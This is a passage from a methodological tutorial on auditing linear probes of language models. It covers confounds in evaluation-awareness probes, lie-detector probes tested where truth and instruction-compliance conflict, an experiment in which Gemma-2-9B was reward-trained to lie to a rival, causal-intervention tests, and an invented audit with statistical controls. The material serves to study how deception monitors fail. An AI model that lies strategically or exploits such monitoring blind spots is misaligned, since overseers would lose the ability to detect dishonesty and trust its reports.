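### What the second probe may have learned

That conclusion does not follow, because the prompts in each cell come from a different source. A probe could score well by learning to put MuTual lines and benchmark questions in one class and ShareGPT requests and DeepSeek-V3's rewrites in the other. The test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, so this rule would work equally well on them.

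The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. The opening line of a conversation rarely shows that it comes from a benchmark, so the probe is probably detecting the style or length of the lines. Devbunova matched length only between the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT requests. MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts, so shortness is a cue for "evaluation" in the pooled data.

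A linear probe could easily learn such a rule. If the four cells form compact clusters in 4,096 dimensions, the probe can probably separate any two of them from the other two.

This suggests an easy control. The four cells can be split into two pairs in three ways: by context, by format, and by a third grouping that matches neither, which puts benchmark questions with ShareGPT requests and MuTual lines with rewritten requests. The context probe's accuracy averages about 98 per cent over the four cells. If a probe trained on the third grouping did just as well, the 98 per cent would not be evidence that the model represents context.

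The labels are also debatable. A user request rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, so treating it as one is reasonable. The result is a false alarm only if "evaluation" refers to where the text came from. Real requests that already have this format, such as a student's pasted homework question, would be better examples for that cell.

### Testing on new sources

Testing the second probe on sources it wasn't trained on would show whether it depends on recognising its sources. Every cell needs at least two sources, one for training and one for testing. For example, the experimenter could train on MMLU, ARC, MuTual and ShareGPT, and test on GSM8K, a second dialogue benchmark and WildChat, another collection of real conversations. DeepSeek-V3 should also rewrite some of the benchmark questions, so that its style occurs in both classes.

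A probe that had only memorised the style of each source should score near chance on sources held out of training. A high score there would therefore rule out memorised style, but the probe could still be using a cue that all the sources in a class share, such as careful spelling in benchmarks. With only a few sources, the result could also depend heavily on which ones the experimenter holds out, so rotating them is worthwhile.

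Devbunova's experiment includes 920 harmful requests from new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Both probes classified all of them as deployment. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. We would also expect this result if the second probe had learned to recognise its training sources. However, many of these requests could pass for real misuse, so the result is not decisive.

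New sources are not enough if the test data still contain the cue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, then tested it on four separate datasets. The matching makes the direction less likely to reflect length or topic, although Noël's experiments show that the wording of such pairs still changes the direction considerably. But the test compares benchmark prompts with real chats, which differ in format, so format needs to be crossed with prompt type in the test data too.

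### Truth probes on crossed data

Truth probes have a similar problem, because in most training data the true answer is also the one that the instructions ask for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes where the two conflict. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The answer "[11]" is false but uses the square brackets, while "(13)" is true but doesn't. On Llama 3.3 70B, every older probe except one scored below chance, and the exception reversed true and false on another test.

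To separate truth from compliance, the experimenters added forced-opposite questions, in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, to a training set of true and false statements. They inserted both answers to each question and labelled each answer by whether it was correct. The false answer is the compliant one, and the model assigns it more than 99 per cent of the probability it divides between the two. Together, these questions and the plain statements cover all four combinations of truth and compliance.

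They also tested the probes on 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. In the first version of the test, true answers follow an ordinary system prompt and false ones follow the persona's prompt, so the prompt alone predicts the label. The second version matches the prompts by placing both answers after the persona's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes.

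| Training data for the probe | Persona test, different prompts | Persona test, same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kinds of statement, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

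As von Klinski and colleagues say, the perfect compliance score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate compliance from truth. The gain from 0.885 to 0.976 is more informative because the probe's training data contained no personas. Some of that gain may come from chemical symbols, a third topic that the new training set also added. The probe with by far the most training data did worst of the four on compliance, so more data of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem.

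A probe can pass these tests without detecting truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the compliance test and on two similar tests, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The tests must fail to cover at least one other cue.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why ordinary held-out data cannot reveal the problem. In the experiment, a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. On rival trials they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels add up to 1.

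Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. A probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. But the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials, so more of those trials could not have separated the two, and a lack of data is unlikely to explain a score near zero.

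In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100 per cent accurate on held-out ally trials, where the labels agree, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, where the labels disagree. Accuracy on the ally trials did not predict which label each probe's output would match on the rival trials.

Crossing can also show that a supposed truth signal mostly tracks something else. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) crossed whether an answer is correct with whether the model itself later judges it correct. For each question, Lu kept one right and one wrong answer by the same model. To find the correctness direction, Lu subtracted the average vector for wrong answers from the average for right ones, separately for answers the model endorsed and answers it rejected, and then averaged the two differences. Lu calculated the self-judgement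 direction in the same way.

Lu then tested directions found on maths questions on film questions, and vice versa, in four models, using answers where correctness and self-judgement disagreed. The self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction had AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness, so it usually ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected. These results cover only confident judgements on questions where the model's answers varied.

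A direction calculated from all four cells can fail in this way because the effects of correctness and self-judgement may overlap. Let **a** be the effect of correctness on the vector and **j** the effect of self-judgement. Ignoring noise, the vector for a right but rejected answer differs from that for a wrong but endorsed one by 2(**a** − **j**). Along the direction **a**, their scores differ by 2(|**a**|² − **a**·**j**), so the wrong answer scores higher if **a**·**j** is larger than |**a**|². Averaging over the cells removes self-judgement from the estimate of **a**, but it doesn't make **a** perpendicular to **j**. A classifier trained on all four cells could correct for the overlap, but Lu did not test this.

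### Decodable without being useful

Even if crossed data show that a probe detects the property itself, the model may not use that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders on tasks for which a property was useless, then tested whether a probe could still find it.

Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on natural language inference, the task of classifying how a premise relates to a hypothesis using one of three labels. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. They built two more sets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained encoders on ordinary subsets of the same size.

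They then froze each encoder and trained a probe on separate sentences in which the property did vary. The probe's training and test data did not share the words most closely tied to each label. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, where chance is 50.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors: ordinary data | Property constant | Word vectors learned from scratch: ordinary data | Property constant |
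|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed the probe's accuracy on it. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, since accuracy was considerably lower with vectors learned from scratch. Even with those, accuracy was above chance and about the same whether or not the property varied in the encoder's training data.

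A synthetic task makes it clear what information the encoder needs. In one used by Ravichander and colleagues, the encoder reads two strings of *a*s and *b*s and decides whether they start with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. An LSTM with 200 units solved the task perfectly, and a probe on its vectors detected whether a *c* was present with 90.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.2 per cent for always guessing the most common answer.

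The *c* was independent of the first letters and of the correct answer, so the probe could not have detected it through anything the task required. The encoder had kept information about the *c* even though it was irrelevant to the task. Training does not penalise an encoder for keeping such information if it has spare capacity, and encoders with fewer units did retain less of it. Even an untrained LSTM would probably have kept some trace of the *c*, as untrained encoders do with words.

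Ravichander and colleagues also tried to make the encoder discard the *c* by training it against a second classifier trained to detect it. This failed at all six strengths they tried, as new probes still detected the *c* with 94.5 to 100 per cent accuracy.

A property can become easier to decode as a model relies on it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examines a cue that often goes with entailment, where all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. An ordinary BERT classifier was right on only 38.9 per cent of test pairs where this cue gave the wrong answer. Training that gave less weight to examples a weak model could already solve raised this to 74.0 per cent. But a probe for the cue could then compress its labels by a factor of 4.9, up from 3.2, using Voita and Titov's online code. One possible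 reason is that a model has to detect a misleading cue to correct for it.

### Changing the property and watching the behaviour

To test whether the model uses a property, the experimenter has to change the representation while the model is running and see whether the model's output changes. For a direction **v** of length 1, replacing the vector **h** with **h** + (*q* − **v**·**h**)**v** sets its position along **v** to *q* and leaves everything perpendicular to **v** unchanged. The experimenter can take *q* from another input, so that the model receives a value it would produce naturally.

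In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer factual questions falsely. They split the model's vectors into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13 per cent of the true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 1 per cent.

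The probe's most heavily weighted features are therefore a poor guide to what drives the answers. But the shared features had a larger effect partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose them for their influence on the output. Removing the shared features did not make the model more truthful. In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true".

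An edit that is too large to be realistic can also change a model's behaviour. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Adding a large multiple of the feature's direction at positions from the name to the end of the prompt raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33.0 to 79.0 per cent. Earlier researchers had taken such effects as evidence that the model uses the feature to determine when to abstain.

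Che and Li then edited the feature only at the name. Setting it to a high value that still occurs naturally increased abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to 4.2. A value beyond any they had observed increased it by 12.0 points. They also swapped the feature's values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Giving the known name the unknown name's value produced 12 per cent of the natural difference in abstention, and the reverse swap removed 7 per cent. Neither swap had an effect clearly different from zero.

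The same swaps, applied to a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in a small model, accounted for about 95 per cent of the natural difference in both directions. The method can therefore detect when a model uses features, which makes the weak result for the unknown-name feature more credible.

The main objection to removal tests is that the model may hold other copies of the information, or that later layers may compensate. In Llama 3.1 8B, one direction separates known from unknown names. Inserting its "unknown" value produced 89 per cent of the natural difference, but removing the direction eliminated only 7 per cent. Che and Li accept that compensation could explain this. In another of their experiments, setting a refusal direction to zero at one layer and token reduced refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. From the smaller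 figure alone, a researcher could have concluded that the model barely used the direction.

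## A worked audit of one probing result

The example in this section, including its scores, is invented. Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model represents that a question rests on a false premise, as "Why did Sydney become Australia's capital?" does. The team collects 5,000 questions, half of them with a false premise, and trains a linear probe on 4,000 of them, using the model's vector for each question's last token. The probe classifies 88 per cent of the other 1,000 correctly. The team chose the layer by cross-validation within the 4,000 training questions. It repeats this selection procedure in every control that has layers, because picking the best layer also raises the score of an uninformative probe.

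| Run, from cheapest to most expensive | Extra work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | None | 0.50 |
| Fresh random vectors | Fit the probe again | 0.50 |
| Shuffled labels | Fit the probe again | 0.51 |
| Fixed random vectors, one per word | Fit the probe again | 0.79 |
| Word counts | Fit a text classifier | 0.84 |
| Untrained encoder | Run all the questions through a random network | 0.81 |
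| Rebuilt data | Write and label 5,000 new questions | 0.71 trained, 0.55 untrained, 0.52 word counts |

### The controls that need no encoder run

The two classes are equally common, so always giving the same answer scores 0.50. The probe's score of 0.88 beats that baseline, which shows only that something in the vectors predicts the label for questions like these.

Fresh random vectors also score 0.50. Class frequencies therefore don't explain the 0.88, and the procedure doesn't produce high scores from noise. The team still can't tell whether cues in the text explain the score, because replacing the encoder's output with random vectors also removes all information about the text.

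The probe scores 0.51 with shuffled labels. This result adds little, because for a probe with one input, shuffling the labels is almost the same control as the previous one. The team can now say that the score depends on the link between the real vectors and the real labels. If they stopped here, they could report two passed controls and a lead of 37 points.

For the next control, the team assigns each word a fixed random vector and averages the vectors in each question. The average records which words a question contains and, through its norm, roughly how many. A probe trained on these averages scores 0.79, which is 29 points above chance, compared with 38 for the original probe.

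A classifier using only word counts reaches 0.84, which accounts for 34 of the probe's 38 points above chance. The team finds the reason in the classifier's largest weights. The people who wrote the false-premise questions usually began with "why", while the other questions came from a search log and often begin with "when" or "who". The team can conclude that vocabulary would be enough for most of the score, but not that the probe relies on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* compares 90 per cent for its probes with 73 for word counts, and concludes that surface wording does not fully explain the probes' accuracy. The team's 4-point lead supports even that modest conclusion less well, because a slightly better text classifier might close the gap.

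Shuffling labels only among questions with the same opening word would have exposed the cue earlier. "Why" would still have predicted a false premise, so the score would have stayed well above 0.50. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks word categories in a small language model during training, uses a similar control. It shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and spelling, so those features still predict the shuffled labels.

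### The untrained encoder and the rebuilt questions

The untrained encoder scores 0.81. A random network preserves information about the words in a question, so a high score was likely here. The 7-point gap suggests training made the label easier to extract from these questions, but it doesn't show how. Trained vectors place "why" close to "how come", which alone could help a probe exploit the cue.

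The team therefore writes new questions in groups of four, crossing two subjects with two facts:

| Question | Premise |
|---|---|
| Why did Canberra become Australia's capital? | True |
| Why did Sydney become Australia's capital? | False |
| Why did Sydney host the 2000 Olympics? | True |
| Why did Canberra host the 2000 Olympics? | False |

Every word now occurs equally often with both labels. All four questions must stay on the same side of the train-test split. If only the first three were in the training data, "Canberra" and "Olympics" would appear there only with true premises, and a word classifier would get the fourth question wrong.

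The team retrains every classifier on 4,000 of the new questions and tests it on the other 1,000. The word-count classifier falls to 0.52, so the vocabulary cue is gone. The untrained encoder scores 0.55 and the trained one 0.71. The team can now conclude that training made it easier to extract which subjects and facts belong together. The result does not separate truth from familiarity, since "Canberra" and "capital" often occur together in ordinary text. It also doesn't show whether the model uses this information when it answers.

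Some published probes do better than others when compared with a text-only baseline. Garg calculated such baselines for several well-known probes. For probes that detect whether a statement is true, a classifier on word and character sequences scored 0.97 to 0.99 on statements comparing two numbers, so a probe could add little. When Garg trained that classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97. For probes that infer a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation, the text-only baseline was 0.92 to 0.98 and the probes scored 0.94 to 0.98. Those conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user. The invented audit was also inconclusive before the team rebuilt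 its data.

### Why the scores do not subtract

The estimate of the encoder's share of the score depends on the baseline and the dataset. Subtracting 0.84 from 0.88 gives 0.04, subtracting the untrained encoder's score gives 0.07, and subtracting the score for fixed random vectors gives 0.09. On the rebuilt data, the lead over word counts is 0.19.

These differences don't match because the sources of the score overlap. A probe could identify "Why did Sydney become Australia's capital?" as a false-premise question from the word "why" or from the false fact. Suppose the facts alone would also give an accuracy of 0.71 on the original questions. That is 0.21 above chance, and the accuracy from word counts is 0.34 above chance. If the two contributions were separate, adding both to the chance level of 0.5 would give an accuracy of 1.05, which is impossible.

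Subtracting the baseline's score can even leave the encoder with a negative result. Hewitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Few words are that ambiguous, so the representation would score below a word-identity baseline, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. They found a milder version of this problem in the language model RoBERTa, where subtracting the baseline's score made part-of-speech information seem to fade in the later layers. Giving the baseline to both probes showed that only the information already present in the word embeddings had faded.

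The team could likewise include the word counts as input to both of its probes. The difference between the two scores would show how much the model's vector adds to the word counts, but it would still not show how much of the original 0.88 came from each.

### Three other outcomes

Suppose fresh random vectors had scored 0.62 instead of 0.50. No probe can predict labels from noise, so the procedure must have a fault, and the team can't trust the 0.88 until it finds the fault. One possible cause is selecting dimensions before splitting the data. If the team kept the 100 of 4,096 dimensions that correlate best with the labels over all 5,000 questions, random vectors would score about 0.62, because some random dimensions match the test labels by luck and the selection tends to keep them. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, a study of cancer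 detection, cites an experiment in which this mistake produced perfect classification of fake data.

Shuffled labels would miss the fault if the team shuffled them after selecting the dimensions. Random vectors don't reveal questions that appear in both the training and the test data, because each copy gets its own random vector and the score stays at 0.50. The team has to search for these duplicates separately. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish eight types of leakage, meaning faults that inflate a model's apparent performance. They reproduced studies that predict civil wars and found errors that no reader could have caught from the papers alone. A reviewer therefore needs the code as well as the random-vector baseline score.

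If the untrained encoder had matched the trained one at 0.88, the original questions would give no evidence that training matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar tie for the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 sentences and 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Every pre-trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In the invented case, the rebuilt questions could still separate the two encoders, because an easy cue may have raised both to the same score on the original questions. If the untrained encoder also reached 0.71 on the rebuilt questions, the team would have to drop its claim about training.

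If the trained encoder had instead scored 0.51 on the rebuilt questions, the original 0.88 would be no evidence of anything beyond the cue. The usual probe in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* failed like this once prompt format no longer matched the label. But before concluding that the model doesn't represent false premises, the team should check whether the new questions are too hard. If the model hasn't learned who hosted the 2000 Olympics, no probe can read the answer from its vectors.

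Garg uses small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies to show how much this can matter. On noisier data, a probe's *R*², the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest *R*² that any method could reach from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered about four fifths of the improvement that the full input gave over a simple baseline, so its *R*² fell because the data had become less informative, rather than because the representation had.

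### How uncertain the scores are

An accuracy *p* on *n* independent test items has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.010 for an accuracy of 0.88, 0.012 for 0.84, 0.014 for 0.71 and 0.016 for 0.50. The 95 per cent interval for the probe's 0.88 extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 0.86 to 0.90.

The standard error of a difference depends on how often the two classifiers are right about the same items. Suppose the probe and the word counts compare as follows on the original test questions:

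| | Word counts right | Word counts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 790 | 90 |
| Probe wrong | 50 | 70 |

Only the 140 questions that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If *b* is 90 and *c* is 50, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 0.040, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = 0.012. The 95 per cent interval is 0.017 to 0.063. Treating the two scores as independent would raise the standard error to 0.015. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard choice for two classifiers on the same items, gives (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 11.4 and a *p*-value of about 0.0007. The lead over this word-count classifier is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may still come from a cue.

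Pairing also reduces the number of test items needed, by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between language models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). Even with pairing, 1,000 items are too few to detect small differences reliably. By a formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the team would need about 2,700 items to detect a 2-point lead 80 per cent of the time, assuming the same amount of disagreement as in the table.

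All these formulas assume independent items, but the rebuilt questions come in groups of four. A model that gets one of the four questions about Canberra and Sydney right will tend to get the others right too. If the correlation within groups is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the standard error of the 0.71 rises from 0.014 to 0.018. The correction can be much larger. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. For statistics without a simple formula, such as a difference between two AUROCs, the team can resample whole groups with replacement 1,000 times and report the middle 95 per cent of the results.

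The standard errors so far account only for the choice of test questions. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the split into training and test data causes much more variation than the random initial weights, so repeating the split is more useful than repeating the seed. A linear probe with a weight penalty, trained until it converges, reaches the same solution from any seed, so agreement between seeds can be misleading. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.625 with all three seeds. But every score in that comparison is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items and a standard error of about 0.07.

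The team in this invented audit can run ten random splits, and a neural probe would also need about five seeds per split. Random vectors and shuffled labels take little enough compute for 100 draws of each, which allow a *p*-value as low as 1/101. The untrained-encoder control needs 20 random networks to get a *p*-value below 0.05. If that takes too much compute, the team should run five and list every score. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a study that switches off parts of a model, Xu (2026) accepts a single random control when that control's effect is small, but recommends at least five when the effect is large or surprising.

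The number of draws also changes how to read the shuffled-label score. A single run at 0.51 is well within one standard error of chance, but a mean of 0.51 over 100 independent shuffles of all the labels would be more than six standard errors above chance, and the team should look for a fault. A report should therefore give the standard deviation over draws, which shows how far a single run may stray, and the number of draws, so that readers can also calculate the standard error of the mean.

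### A checklist for authors and reviewers

- What did the authors randomise: vectors, labels, words or weights? If vectors, did they draw a new one for each example or one for each word?
- How many draws, seeds and splits did they run, and did every draw go through the whole procedure, including any selection of dimensions?
- What spread do they report? The author checklist reproduced in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) asks what varies behind each error bar, and whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.
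- On which data did they choose the layer, and did the controls get the same choice? *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chooses the layer on two seeds and scores it on a third. It also states that the settings for its main analysis were chosen after the full search, not in advance.
- Does each claim match a control that can support it?

| Control | Repeats | Claim it supports if the real probe clearly beats it |
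|---|---|---|
| Fresh random vectors | 100 draws | Class frequencies don't explain the score |
| Shuffled labels | 100 shuffles | The score depends on the link between vectors and labels |
| Fixed random vectors | 20 draws | Word identity alone is not enough for this probe |
| Word counts | The probe's own splits | These text features are not enough for this classifier |
| Untrained encoder | 20 networks, or 5 with every score listed | Training made the label easier to extract |
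| Word counts and untrained encoder on rebuilt data | 10 splits that keep groups together | Training made the label easier to extract without the cue that the authors removed |
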